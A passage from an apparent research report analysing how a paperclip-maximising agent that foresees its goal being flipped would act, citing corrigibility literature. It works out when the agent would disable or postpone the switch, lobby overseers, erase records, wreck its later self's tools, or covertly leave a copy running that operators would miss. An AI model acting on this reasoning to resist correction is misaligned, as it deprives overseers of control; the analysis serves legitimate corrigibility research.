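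An agent might also be unsure whether the flip will happen and assign it a probability q. If the agent builds the factory, it ends with 360 clips if the flip doesn't happen and none if it does. If it uses the vault, it ends with 40 clips after a flip. Without a flip, it can still build the factory on days 6 to 9 and run it on day 10, ending with 100 clips.

Factory: 360(1 − q)
Vault: 40q + 100(1 − q)

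The vault is better than the factory only if q is more than 13/15 (about 87%). An agent 80% sure of the flip would still build the factory, so an observer could easily conclude that it did not foresee the flip.

### A Russian who expects to lose his ideals

Parfit (1984) gave a human example with the same structure in *Reasons and Persons*. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse consent if he ever changes his mind. He tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me" (quoted in Futility Closet, *Persons and Promises*, 2016). If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased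 to exist.

The Russian meets both premises. If he didn't expect his ideals to fade, he would wait for his inheritance, and in middle age he might keep it. If he expected the change but judged the future by the views he would hold then, he would have no reason to sign anything. Like an agent that is unsure whether it will flip, he thinks only that his ideals may fade. Signing is worthwhile even if he is fairly confident that they will last, because the document does what he already intends to do and he gives up very little. The paperclip agent needs much stronger evidence that it will flip, because it gives up most of its possible production for the vault.

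Parfit used the case to explore personal identity and what it implies for promises. As the Prindle Institute (2022) summarises it, the young man's point is that "he" will no longer exist if his mind changes, so the man who asks to revoke the pledge will have no right to do so. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complex than Parfit thought, and that his view of identity might be much harder to live with than he allowed.

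A paperclip maximiser doesn't need any view about identity. The realistic formula depends on what the later policy will do, which is the same whether we call the minimiser a later stage of the same agent or a new agent in the same hardware. The Russian needs his claim about identity because he relies on his wife rather than a vault, and he must persuade her to keep her promise even if the man she is then married to objects.

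### Whose goal counts

LessWrong contributors have disagreed about the second premise. In 2025, one described an agent whose goal is to produce cups, and which knows that its goal will change to producing paperclips on New Year's Eve. The only thing it can do is start a paperclip factory, which would not affect the number of cups. The contributor thought the agent should start the factory at once, and concluded that alignment is impossible, since nobody can guarantee that a goal will never change.

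One reply made small changes to the example. If the factory reduced the expected number of cups even slightly, the agent would wait until its goal had changed. If another act would produce slightly more cups, the agent would do that instead, and it would make the change of goal less likely if it could. The original answer seems natural only because the example leaves the agent with nothing to do for its present goal. Starting the factory now or later makes no difference to the number of cups, so the agent has no reason to pick either.

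A sign flip removes the tie, because no plan can serve both u and minus u. An agent that builds a furnace for its future self acts against its present goal. Unlike in the story about cups, it has no neutral way to prepare.

In an exchange about a paperclip maximiser that turns into a minimiser, a defender of the early-preparation view said that the other side valued an outcome by the agent's current utility function, while he valued it by the function in effect when the outcome arrives. He argued that a newly built paperclip maximiser that doesn't yet know what factories are for might destroy some, so it would do better to respect what it will value later. He also argued that since nobody can predict which goal an agent will end up with, it should gather power, which is useful for any goal.

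His opponent replied to the first argument that the agent in question changes its mind about means. It still wants clips, and it learns that factories produce them. Caution about unfamiliar means serves the agent's current goal, whereas indifference to a reversal of that goal would damage it. This seems right, and it also answers most of the second argument. Extra power helps an agent pursue any goal, but if a minimiser will inherit that power, the maximiser has reason to leave the minimiser as little as possible. Being ready to pursue any goal is valuable now only to an agent that already cares about succeeding at whatever goal it has later. The hedonistic agent judges the future this way, and the second argument assumes this way of judging without giving a reason for it.

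The opposing side also makes an assumption, which is that having a goal includes judging the future by it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality, the requirement to take the means to one's ends, doesn't by itself oblige an agent to keep its goal. They claim that an agent that abandoned its goal would not be instrumentally irrational for doing so, but they don't predict that AI systems will abandon theirs.

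A critic of the paper simplified one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, and she doesn't press it. On the first day she paints, as her goal requires, and on the second day she no longer has the goal, so on the paper's account she is never irrational. The critic replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one.

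In the ten-day example, the corresponding moment is day 5, when the agent could seal the vault. If it makes more loose clips instead, the critic would say that it fails by the goal it has that day. According to the paper's argument, the loss comes on day 6, when the agent no longer has the goal that the loss would frustrate.

In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one commenter suspected that the paper relied on a very short-sighted agent. Suppose that two acts each produce 10 paperclips, and the second also changes the agent's goal to cakes. An agent that counts only the next step's clips doesn't care which act it takes, while one that counts the clips it will make over its lifetime avoids the second. So the agent's present utility function gives it a reason to prepare for the switch only if that function counts what happens afterwards. If u were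 the number of clips at the end of day 5, the agent in the ten-day example would build the factory, since 60 clips are more than the 50 it could make by hand, and it would not care what happened after that.

The same commenter cited Everitt and colleagues, and suggested that the paper must assume either that the agent doesn't evaluate the future or that it doesn't use its current goal to do so. Southan denied both, arguing that an agent could use its current goal to evaluate the future and still treat a failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have that goal when the failure happens. But an agent that ignores such failures is not using the realistic formula, which scores every later step by the agent's present utility function, even those at which the agent will have a different one.

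What rationality requires has little effect on what an agent does if the agent chooses by a formula. If its designers build in the realistic formula, it will seal the vault whether or not philosophers would call it irrational to leave the vault open. But the paper's argument matters to anyone who hoped to derive the second premise from the mere fact that an agent has a goal. Southan accepted that AI systems would plausibly preserve their goals for other reasons.

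Another commenter distinguished two ways an agent can add up the value of its future states. It can value every state by the function it has at the start, or value each state by the function it has at the time. An agent that uses its starting function protects its goal, while one that uses the function of the time would immediately rewrite itself to have a goal that is very easy to achieve, as the hedonistic chess program does. The commenter believed that people had also tried to write a formula for an agent that is indifferent to having its goal changed, but had not yet found a satisfying one.

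## What a foreseen switch gives the agent reason to do

Suppose the makers of a paperclip maximiser tell it that in a year or two they will certainly change its utility function to one that leaves out paperclips. A commenter under *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function* reasoned that it would first try to prevent the change. If it couldn't, it would look for an arrangement that made clip production worthwhile for its later self, or start other clip-making processes that would continue without it, such as new paperclip maximisers. If all this failed, it would make as many clips as it could in the time left, regardless of the harm to anything else.

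The commenter was considering a change to some other goal, and the advice is different for a sign flip. Making as many clips as possible achieves little if the later self will destroy them, and no arrangement can suit both selves. The agent also has reason to protect its clips from its later self and to switch itself off before that self can act.

The table applies these options to an agent in the ten-day example that foresees the switch and judges day 10 by its present utility function. The figures were calculated for this report and assume that a day's work disables the switch with probability q, that the agent can switch itself off without penalty, and that it can set up a copy of itself in a day.

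| What the agent does by the end of day 5 | Clips at the end of day 10 |
|---|---|
| Makes 50 clips by hand | 0 |
| Builds the factory and makes 60 clips | 0 |
| Makes 40 clips by hand and seals them in the vault | 40 |
| Builds the factory, makes 60 clips and switches itself off | 60 |
| Tries to disable the switch, then builds the factory | 300q on average |
| Builds the factory, puts a copy in charge and switches itself off | 300 |

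### Making clips early and keeping them safe

A foreseen switch leaves the agent less time to benefit from an investment. Suppose the switch comes at the end of day s and the agent spends its last day before the switch sealing the vault. It saves 10(s − 1) clips working by hand and 60(s − 5) with the factory. If the switch comes at the end of day 5, the agent works by hand, because that saves 40 clips and the factory would save none. If the switch came a day later, the agent would save more with the factory, 60 clips compared with 50.

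Sealing clips in the vault usually saves more of them than continuing to make clips and leaving them loose. The agent would need more than 250 loose clips at the end of day 5 for any to survive. Leaving the clips loose is the better plan only if the switch comes at the end of day 9. By then the factory has made 300 clips and the minimiser has time to destroy 50, which leaves 250. Stopping a day early to seal the vault would save 240.

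The commenter's paperclip maximiser knew only that the change would come at some point between one and two years away. Such uncertainty makes early protection more valuable. Suppose the switch in the ten-day example is equally likely to come at the end of day 3, 4 or 5. If the agent waits until day 5 to seal its vault, it has a one in three chance of saving 40 clips, for an average of about 13. If it seals 20 clips on day 3, it saves them for certain. It can then make 10 more on day 4 and, if it is still a maximiser, seal them in a second vault on day 5, which raises the average to about 23.

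An agent can also ask others to protect what it cares about. Another commenter in the same discussion imagined telling someone, "Tonight, I am going to sneak into your house and rewire your brain", so that the person would want to commit mass murder. The sensible response is to tell somebody who can stop that future self, rather than buy knives today to help it. A paperclip maximiser could likewise warn clip owners who have their own reasons to keep their clips.

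### Leaving the later self less to work with

Miller and Yampolskiy's *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) considers an AI with the same problem as Strotz's planner. They suggest that the AI might constrain its future self by reducing that self's intelligence and resources, or by cutting off or corrupting some of its information.

The hope behind the blinding strategy is that the weakened self will follow the old plan. It knows what its past self wanted, still shares most of those preferences, and recognises that its past self could make much better decisions, so following the old plan may be safer than making a bad decision of its own.

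This reasoning fails after a sign flip, because the two selves share no preferences about clips. If the maximiser leaves a note on how best to preserve the clips, the minimiser learns what to undo. The maximiser therefore has reason to leave no instructions and to erase its records of where the clips are. It also has more reason to weaken its later self. Miller and Yampolskiy warn that an agent with a less intelligent future self risks poor decisions, but a minimiser's poor decisions would leave more clips in existence, which the maximiser wants.

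Suppose the ten-day agent has no vault. It makes 40 clips by hand, then spends day 5 wrecking the tools its later self would use to destroy the clips. If this cuts the rate of destruction from 50 clips a day to 5, the minimiser destroys 25 in five days and 15 survive. The vault would save all 40, but an agent with clips in many places might find it easier to wreck one set of tools than to seal every store.

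For the same reason, the agent should use up general-purpose resources before the switch. If it still has money on day 5, it should spend the money on more wire or a stronger vault rather than leave it for the minimiser.

### Preventing or postponing the switch

Clip production will still stop on day 5 under all the protective measures. Disabling the switch would save the later production too, so an agent may try this even when the attempt will probably fail.

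In the ten-day example, the agent spends day 1 on the switch and days 2 to 5 on the factory. If the attempt succeeds, the factory runs for five days and makes 300 clips. If it fails, the new minimiser takes over an empty factory and the final count is zero. The vault yields 40 clips for certain, so prevention is the better plan when

300q > 40, or q > 2/15, which is about 0.13.

The agent would therefore try to disable the switch even if the odds against success were six to one. If it could also switch itself off at the end of day 5 without losing any clips, as in the table, it would have a safe alternative worth 60 clips, and would try to disable the switch only if q exceeded 0.2.

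The threshold falls if the agent can see at once whether the attempt worked. After a failure on day 1, it can still make 30 clips by hand on days 2 to 4 and seal them on day 5. Its expected count is 300q + 30(1 − q), which is more than 40 when q is greater than 1/27, or about 0.04. But if the operators responded to a failed attempt by flipping the agent immediately, it would have no time to make or seal any clips, and the threshold would return to 0.13. Operators who watch for tampering and respond quickly therefore make an attempt less attractive, even if the switch itself is no harder to disable.

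Postponing the switch can also help, provided the agent gains enough time. If a day's work delays the switch by one day, the agent has as much time left as before and saves 40 clips. If it delays the switch by two days, the agent has time to build the factory, run it for a day and seal the vault, which saves 60 clips. A three-day delay allows two days of factory production, which saves 120 clips.

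*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has a small example in which the agent can prevent the switch with almost no effort. An agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is the number of diamonds there times one parameter, plus the number of rocks there times another, and each parameter is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the initial parameters reward rocks instead. If the agent visits the user's square, the user sets the rock parameter to −1 and the diamond parameter to +1. Since each parameter has only two possible values, this correction appears to multiply the entire reward function by −1, though the paper doesn't call it a sign flip.

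In the paper's analysis of optimal agents, a realistic agent walks around the user, leaves the parameters alone and gathers rocks. An ignorant agent doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. A standard reinforcement learner, which judges the future as the hedonistic agent does, sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. The realistic agent's resistance would look mild from outside, because the agent attacks nobody and only takes a different route.

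Preventing the switch usually takes more resources than a detour. In the ten-day example, the agent that disables the switch ends with 300 clips, while an agent that never faced a switch could make 360. The difference is 60 clips because the first agent spends a day on the switch. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which describes a way to construct goals that accept updates, mentions the same loss. If a goal accepts updates, the resources an agent would have used to prevent them under its original goal are free for other uses.

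### A car factory that lobbies

An agent can also influence the people who decide when to change its goal. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. At each step it can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars or do nothing. It can also build 9 petrol cars and use the rest of its capacity to lobby people to press the button that changes its goal earlier or later.

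The button means that the people have decided to stop petrol car production. Each new petrol car earns a reward of 2 before they press it and −2 afterwards, while a new electric car always earns 1. If the agent doesn't lobby, the people press the button at the end of step 6. Each lobbying action moves the press by a number of steps set by a parameter called lobbying power. The agent doesn't have to learn any of this, because it makes predictions with a copy of the program that runs the simulated world. It discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

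| Lobbying power | Steps spent lobbying for delay | When the people press the button |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | After step 6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | After step 7 |
| 0.3 | 4 | After step 8 |
| 0.6 | 12 | After step 14 |
| 1.0 | 19 | After step 25 |
| 5.0 | 4 | Not within the 25 steps |

With no lobbying power, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars for the other nineteen. If it has any power, it lobbies for a delay. At a power of 1.0, it builds petrol cars normally for five steps, lobbies for nineteen, and has one ordinary step left before the press happens and the factory's life ends. At 5.0, it needs to lobby only once every five steps to keep the press from ever happening. Judging resistance by how often the agent lobbies would therefore make the most powerful agent look fairly cooperative.

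The reason is that the agent gains more reward by lobbying than it loses, according to a calculation added here that ignores the discount. For each lobbying step, the agent gives up one petrol car, or 2 units of reward. In each extra step before the press, it earns 20 units from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones, a gain of 10. At a power of 0.6, it gives up 12 petrol cars, worth 24 units, and gains eight extra steps, worth 80.

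Holtman then kept the lobbying power at 0.6 and varied the reward for electric cars built after the press. At 1.5, the agent still lobbied for a delay, though less than at 1. At exactly 2, it did not lobby, because electric cars after the press earned as much as petrol cars before it. At 2.5 and above, it lobbied for an earlier press. A designer could therefore remove the incentive by choosing a reward that balances exactly, but Holtman points out that this would have to be done before the agent starts. If people chose the reward when they pressed the button, the agent would have reason to influence that choice too.

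The factory differs from a sign flip because only the reward for petrol cars changes sign. Electric cars stay worth 1, so the agent still has something useful to do after the press. Multiplying the whole first reward function by −1 would make petrol cars worth −2 and electric cars −1. Every car would then count against the agent, so it would do nothing after the press. Each step of delay would gain it 20 units instead of 10, so it would have twice as much reason to lobby.

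The rewards also apply only to new cars. After the press, the agent gains nothing by destroying petrol cars it built earlier, so it has no reason to protect them beforehand. A paperclip minimiser does gain by destroying old clips, because its utility function counts all existing clips.

Holtman's agent also differs in having one reward function throughout, which includes the state of the button. Suppose people instead replaced the agent's reward function with the second set of rewards, and the agent judged everything by the first set until then. With the original numbers, its lobbying would not change, because it would still value the later electric cars at 1 each and gain 10 units from each step of delay. But raising the later reward for electric cars to 2 would no longer stop the lobbying, because the agent would judge those cars by its first function, which still values them at 1. A balance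 that works for an agent with one fixed function can therefore fail for an agent whose function somebody replaces.

The two designs would also differ if the agent could build a second petrol line that nobody could stop. With a single function, the agent would lose 2 units for every car the line made after the press, so it would have a reason not to build the line. With a replaced function, until the press the agent would count those same cars as a gain, so it would have reason to build the line, just as a paperclip maximiser has reason to leave a clip factory running.

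### Switching itself off

Omohundro argued that a chess robot would try to stop people from turning it off, because it cannot play chess once it is off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) states that an optimal agent resists immediate shutdown whenever continuing to operate has a strictly higher expected value than shutting down.

A foreseen sign flip can reverse that comparison, because the value of continuing then has to include what the agent will do as a minimiser. A minimiser might destroy clips, whereas an agent that is off neither makes nor destroys them. This argument extends the paper's formula, which assumes that the agent will go on maximising the same reward.

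In the ten-day example, the agent gains most by switching itself off at the end of day 5, just before its utility function flips. This gives it time to build the factory and run it for a day, so 60 clips survive without a vault. If it switched off earlier, it would produce fewer clips, and after the flip it would have no reason to stop while clips remained.

Switching off works only if the agent stays off. The operators presumably ordered the flip because they wanted a minimiser, so they have reason to turn it back on. If they do so with at least two days left, the minimiser will destroy all 60 clips. Let r be the probability that the agent stays off until the end. Switching off is better than the vault only if 60r is more than 40, so r must be greater than two thirds. With operators nearby, an agent would often do better to seal the vault, or to damage itself so badly that nobody could restart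 it.

### Leaving another agent in charge

If the agent can build a successor with its present utility function, it can let itself flip and still get most of what it wants. In the ten-day example, it builds the factory in four days and spends day 5 setting up a copy that will keep maximising u. It then shuts itself down. The copy runs the factory for five days and makes 300 clips, as many as the agent could expect if an attempt to prevent the flip were certain to succeed.

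Leaving the copy in charge is less effective if the agent does not also switch itself off. If the minimiser could attack only the clips, it would destroy 50 of the 60 that the copy made each day, so 50 would remain after five days. If it could also wreck the factory or the copy, it would do so on day 6, and no clips would remain.

Making a copy is also a gamble if the operators might find it. Suppose they leave it alone with probability c and otherwise stop it and melt all its clips. The agent can expect 300c clips, so copying has a higher expected yield than the vault when c is greater than about 0.13, the same threshold as for prevention.

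Delegation is hard for operators to detect because the agent doesn't touch the switch. They would find a working button and a machine that had shut down, while the factory kept making clips. Holtman lists five requirements that earlier researchers set for a corrigible agent, meaning one that doesn't resist when people correct it or shut it down. One is that the utility function should give the agent reason to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. An agent that foresees its utility function being replaced has the opposite incentive, because a successor that obeyed the operators would end up with the same flipped goal.

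### A change to staples

If the operators planned to switch the agent's goal from clips to staples instead of flipping the sign, the agent would have different reasons to prepare. Its later self would be indifferent to clips, so it might melt them if wire ran short but would otherwise leave them alone. The ten-day agent could build the factory, make 60 clips on day 5 and leave them loose on the floor. It would need no vault and gain nothing by switching itself off.

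The agent would still have a reason to stop the change if its new goal, such as making staples, were harmless to clips. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Making staples would likewise take time that the agent could have spent on clips. In the ten-day example, trying to stop the switch is worthwhile if 300q is more than the 60 clips that the agent would otherwise leave behind, so q must exceed 0.2. A flip to minimising clips lowers the threshold to 0.13, so much of the incentive to prevent a change comes from lost production.

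Unlike a minimiser, a staple maker will also make clips in exchange for resources. The commenter suggested putting money in an account that the later self could open only after making a set number of clips. In the ten-day example, the agent could build the factory and then spend day 5 preparing enough wire to double its later self's daily output of staples. It would lock the wire in a box that opened only after the factory had made 120 clips.

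In its five days, the later self could make five ordinary days' worth of staples if it ignored the box. If it ran the clip factory for two days and opened the box, it could make six ordinary days' worth by working at double speed for the remaining three, so it would accept the bargain. The earlier self would also do better, since 120 clips would exist on day 10 instead of 60. The box is needed because the earlier self will no longer be there to enforce the bargain.

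This deal gives the agent another reason to leave the switch alone. With 120 clips to lose, it would try to disable the switch only if q were above 0.4.

### Why the two selves cannot make a deal after a sign flip

Suppose the agent offers its future minimising self a deal. It may involve money, wire, promises or a lottery, but all that matters is the expected value of u if the later self accepts, compared with its expected value if the later self refuses. The earlier self gains only if

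E(u given the deal) > E(u given no deal).

The later self gains only if

E(−u given the deal) > E(−u given no deal).

Multiplying both sides of the second condition by −1 reverses the inequality:

E(u given the deal) < E(u given no deal).

No deal can make both the maximising and the minimising self better off, because their utility functions are opposite and anything that raises one's expected utility lowers the other's. They can agree only on a deal that makes no difference to either.

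A minimiser would rather be rich than poor, and alive than dead, as the commenter assumed of almost any later self, but its wealth doesn't help the earlier self. Suppose the locked account unlocks after the later self makes 20 clips. A minimiser will make them only if the money will let it get rid of more than 20, in which case the maximiser would have done better never to set up the account.

The commenter also suggested paying somebody to kill the later self unless it made enough clips each year. The minimiser would obey if its death would leave more clips than its obedience. But then the maximiser would prefer to have it killed anyway. More generally, a threat includes a promise not to act if the other side obeys. If the threatened act would raise the clip count, holding it back can only lower that count, so the maximiser should arrange for the act to happen unconditionally.

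The proof assumes that both selves use the same probabilities. Two agents with opposite goals can each expect to win the same bet if they disagree about the odds. A sign flip alone doesn't create such a disagreement, because it doesn't change what the agent knows. The later self may learn more after the switch, but this doesn't help the earlier self. If the later self still knows everything the earlier one knew, it will accept an offer only when its evidence indicates that accepting will lower the clip count. The earlier self, averaging over everything the later self might learn, can therefore only expect to lose by making the offer.

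If the earlier self has erased some of its records, it may know something its later self doesn't and could try to use this to trick the minimiser into a bad bargain. But the minimiser knows who made the offer, and it can refuse anything its predecessor designed without examining the terms, because the predecessor would have no reason to make an offer that lowered the expected count.

The proof also requires a complete reversal, because the agent's earlier and later selves could make deals if the designer left them even one shared goal. Suppose the agent values clips and staples equally, and the operators flip only the sign on clips. Both selves still value staples, so the earlier self could leave the later self better equipped to make them, on condition that some clips survive.

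The agent can also bargain with somebody other than its later self. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) imagines a paperclip maximiser that would normally refuse to switch to the goal of preserving ecosystems, but could plausibly agree if a more powerful AI with that goal kidnapped it and issued an ultimatum. Self-Aware Systems likewise allows that a system may change its goal if it becomes convinced that keeping the goal would serve it worse than changing it.

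An outsider could get the agent to consent to a sign flip in the same way. In the ten-day example, the agent can make at most 360 clips without a switch, so it would do better to accept the flip if somebody credibly offered to store 400 extra clips where the minimiser could never reach them. The outsider can make this offer because it wants something other than fewer clips, whereas the minimiser never would, since the 400 clips are a pure loss to it.

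### Conditions that remove each incentive

In a causal diagram, variables are points, and arrows run from each variable to those it influences. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) uses such diagrams to identify which variables an agent might use its decision to control. The agent's decision can influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to that variable, and the agent can gain by changing the variable only if a path leads from it to the agent's utility.

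*Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that these two requirements can't be weakened on the basis of the diagram alone. If a path leads from the decision through a variable to utility, then at least one model that fits the diagram gives the agent an incentive to control that variable. Other models that fit the diagram may not, because the agent may have to give up more utility than control would gain it. In the ten-day example with q at 0.05, the path exists, but the agent prefers the vault unless it can see at once whether its attempt worked.

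For a sign flip, the relevant path runs from the agent's present decision to the switch, then to the later self's acts, and finally to the number of clips at the end. The table shows the effect of breaking this path at different points. The application to the sign flip is original to this report.

| Condition | What the agent no longer has reason to do | What it may still have reason to do |
|---|---|---|
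| Nothing the agent does can affect the switch | Prevent or postpone it | Protect clips, weaken its later self, switch itself off, set up a successor |
| Nobody can destroy a clip once it exists | Protect finished clips | Prevent the switch, set up a successor |
| The operators will restart the agent at once | Switch itself off in a way they can reverse | Protect clips, prevent the switch, set up a successor |
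| The operators will find and stop any successor in time | Set up a successor | Protect clips, prevent the switch, switch itself off |
| u counts only the clips that exist at the end of day 5 | All of these | Make as many clips as possible by day 5 |

Holtman gives an extreme case of a switch that the agent can't affect. An "Unstoppable Weasel" enters the machine and chews its wiring, which scrambles the reward function. The agent has no reason to use resources fighting the weasel. But if it saw the weasel coming, it could still protect its products or build a successor elsewhere. It may even put more effort into doing so because it can't prevent the switch.

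Indestructible clips have the opposite effect. The ten-day agent would build the factory and make 60 clips, and it wouldn't need a vault. But the switch would still stop the factory from producing up to 300 more clips, so the agent would try to disable the switch if q were greater than 0.2.

If the agent couldn't influence the switch or set up a successor, and the clips were indestructible, it would have nothing to prevent or protect, but it would still plan around the date of the switch. An investment that took six days to pay off would be worthless to it, however much it might have produced by day 10, because the agent would no longer want clips by the time the investment paid off.

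## Utilities whose sign depends on a later observation

An agent has reason to stall the switch, seal a vault or leave a successor in charge if somebody is going to replace its utility function. Armstrong's 2016 post on the sign flip, *One weird trick to turn maximisers into minimisers*, describes an agent that keeps the same function throughout. This function is a sign-uncertain utility, which counts clips as good or bad depending on an event that the agent will observe later. The agent can go from making clips to destroying them simply because it learns how the event turned out.

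### The construction

Let X be an event outside the agent's control, perhaps an astronomical one, that will either happen or not happen at some time t. X equals 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the probability that it happens is a small number ε. The agent's utility function is

u# = (2/ε)Xu − u

With ε = 0.01, this equals 199u if the event happens (X = 1) and −u if it doesn't (X = 0). Multiplying u by 199 doesn't change any choice, so an agent that knows X = 1 maximises u. An agent that knows X = 0 minimises u, and X = 0 has probability 0.99.

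Before t, the agent has to allow for both outcomes. Consider a permanent clip, one that will still exist at the end whatever the agent learns. It counts 199 with probability 0.01 and −1 with probability 0.99:

0.01 × 199 − 0.99 × 1 = 1.99 − 0.99 = 1

This is the clip's value under u itself. The two values are equal for any ε, because (2/ε)X has an expected value of 2. If clips counted 1 when X = 1 and −1 when X = 0, the same clip would be worth 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98. Armstrong's multiplier offsets the rarity of X = 1 by giving that outcome a large weight.

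The calculation must use the agent's own probability for X. If the designers set ε at 0.01 but the agent puts the probability at 0.004, a permanent clip is worth 200 × 0.004 − 1 = −0.2, so the agent counts such clips as bad from the start. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) similarly warn that, for a family of related designs, designers should calculate with the agent's model of the world where it differs from the true one.

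The date t has no effect by itself. If clouds hide the sky that night, the agent carries on making clips. It becomes a minimiser once its probability for X = 1 falls below ε/2, which is 0.005 here. For that to happen, the odds against X = 1 must rise from 99:1 to 199:1, so the agent needs evidence about twice as likely to appear if X = 0 as if X = 1. This fits Armstrong's claim that a little evidence is enough. But a weak hint about X on day 2 could then flip the agent that day, so the designers need an event that nobody can forecast.

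### The ten-day example

Suppose the agent learns the value of X for certain at the end of day 5. Let u₁ be the number of clips at the end of day 10 if X = 1, and u₀ the number if X = 0. With ε = 0.01, the agent's expected utility, worked out here from Armstrong's formula, is

E(u#) = 1.99u₁ − 0.99u₀

The agent's best plan is to build the factory and make 60 clips on day 5. If X = 1, it runs the factory for another five days and ends with 360. If X = 0, it destroys the 60 clips in two days and ends with none. Its expected score is 1.99 × 360 = 716.4.

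An agent that foresaw a replacement on the same date would seal 40 clips in the vault. If the u# agent did the same, it would end up with 40 clips if X = 0 and 100 if X = 1, because in the second case it could still build the factory afterwards. That plan scores 199 − 39.6 = 159.4. The u# agent leaves its clips unprotected because its present utility function already gives a higher score to destroying them if X = 0.

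It doesn't try to avoid learning about X either. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility, because the agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have without it. Tarsney assumes that the agent is certain its utilities won't change, which is true of an agent with u# but not of one that expects somebody to replace its utility function.

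The u# agent will work to get the information. Suppose its only means of observing X is a telescope that needs repair. If it never learns X, it makes 360 clips in either case and scores 360. If it spends day 1 on the repair, it ends with 300 clips if X = 1 and none if X = 0, and scores 597. It would still make the repair if it took two days, for a score of 477.6, even though this gives up a third of its production and the observation will almost certainly make it a minimiser. It would not make a three-day repair, which would score only 358.2.

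### How much is "a bit of u-value"?

The formula also makes the agent prefer clips it can destroy later, which the designers may not want. A permanent clip is worth 1.99 − 0.99 = 1, while a clip the agent can still destroy is worth 1.99, because the agent will keep it if X = 1 and melt it if X = 0. The agent would therefore give up as much as 49.7% of its clips (0.99/1.99) to keep the rest destroyable. If the factory could stamp either 60 clips from an indestructible alloy or 31 from soft wire on day 5, the agent would choose the soft wire, since 31 × 1.99 = 61.69.

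Armstrong noticed this preference and wrote that the agent would sacrifice "a bit of u-value" before t to stay flexible afterwards. The upper limit on that sacrifice is nearly half, which is more than a bit, but the agent may not have to sacrifice anything. In the ten-day example, clips are destroyable unless the agent takes the trouble to seal them. Still, somebody who wanted clips that last would find this agent a poor substitute for a u-maximiser. Making the event rarer doesn't help, because the limit gets closer to one half as ε shrinks.

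Armstrong's remedy is to multiply the first term by a large number, Ω:

u# = Ω(2/ε)Xu − u

With Ω = 100 and ε = 0.01, the expected score becomes 199.99u₁ − 0.99u₀. A permanent clip now counts 199 and a destroyable one 199.99, so the agent would give up at most 0.99/199.99 of its clips, about 0.5%, to keep the rest destroyable. If the factory could make 60,000 permanent clips, the agent would accept up to 297 fewer, compared with nearly 30,000 previously.

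As Armstrong points out, the evidence needed to turn the agent into a minimiser also grows in proportion to Ω. At Ω = 100, the agent becomes a minimiser only when its probability for X = 1 falls below 0.00005. The odds against X = 1 must therefore rise from 99:1 to 19,999:1, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 202:1. The table gives the weight on u after evidence of various strengths. The agent maximises u when the weight is positive and minimises it when the weight is negative.

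| How many times likelier the evidence is if X = 0 | Weight on u, Ω = 1 | Weight on u, Ω = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 1 | 199 |
| 1.5 | 0.34 | 133 |
| 10 | −0.80 | 19 |
| 100 | −0.98 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | −1.00 | −0.80 |

No choice of Ω and ε avoids this trade-off. The largest share of clips that the agent would sacrifice is the ratio of the two coefficients in its expected score, 0.99 to 199.99. The strength of evidence it needs before it switches is the inverse of that ratio, so the two numbers always multiply to 1. For example, an agent that would sacrifice at most one clip in a thousand needs evidence of a thousand to one before it switches.

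Whether this matters depends on the event. Suppose an instrument never gives a false alarm and misses the event once in 10,000 times. If it gives no alarm, the evidence favours X = 0 by 10,000 to 1. Designers could then set Ω at nearly 5,000 and reduce the sacrifice to about 0.01%. Armstrong also concludes that the event needs to be clear and convincing.

A large Ω has a second drawback, which the post doesn't mention. It stops the agent from giving up utility for flexibility, but it also stops the agent from maintaining the telescope that its operators rely on to flip it. At Ω = 100, the agent scores 71,640 if it never learns X and about 71,996 if it learns X for free. That gain is too small to justify even one day's work on the broken telescope, so the agent would leave it broken and remain a maximiser.

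### If the agent can influence the event

All of this assumes that the agent can't affect X. If it can, it has a very strong reason to make X = 1, because clips then count 199 each.

Suppose the agent spends day 1 trying to force the event to happen and succeeds with probability q. If the attempt fails, the event still has its usual 1% chance. Either way, the agent ends with no clips if X = 0, so only the other branch matters. It would have 300 clips there instead of 360, because of the lost day, and the attempt is worthwhile if

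300 × (0.01 + 0.99q) > 360 × 0.01, or q > 0.002.

An agent that knew replacement was certain, with the vault as its alternative, would try to disable the switch only if q were above 0.13. The u# agent would tamper with its trigger even if the odds against success were about 500 to 1. Raising Ω doesn't change this threshold, since Ω multiplies both sides.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. They illustrate the need for this condition with a robot at a concert venue. The robot gives wristbands at the door to visitors it judges old enough to drink, and later works at the bar. Half the visitors are old enough, and two thirds of them look the age they are. For one visitor in a hundred, a human checks the robot's decision, corrects any mistake and penalises the robot by 1 for it. The robot also loses 1 each time it asks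 for identification.

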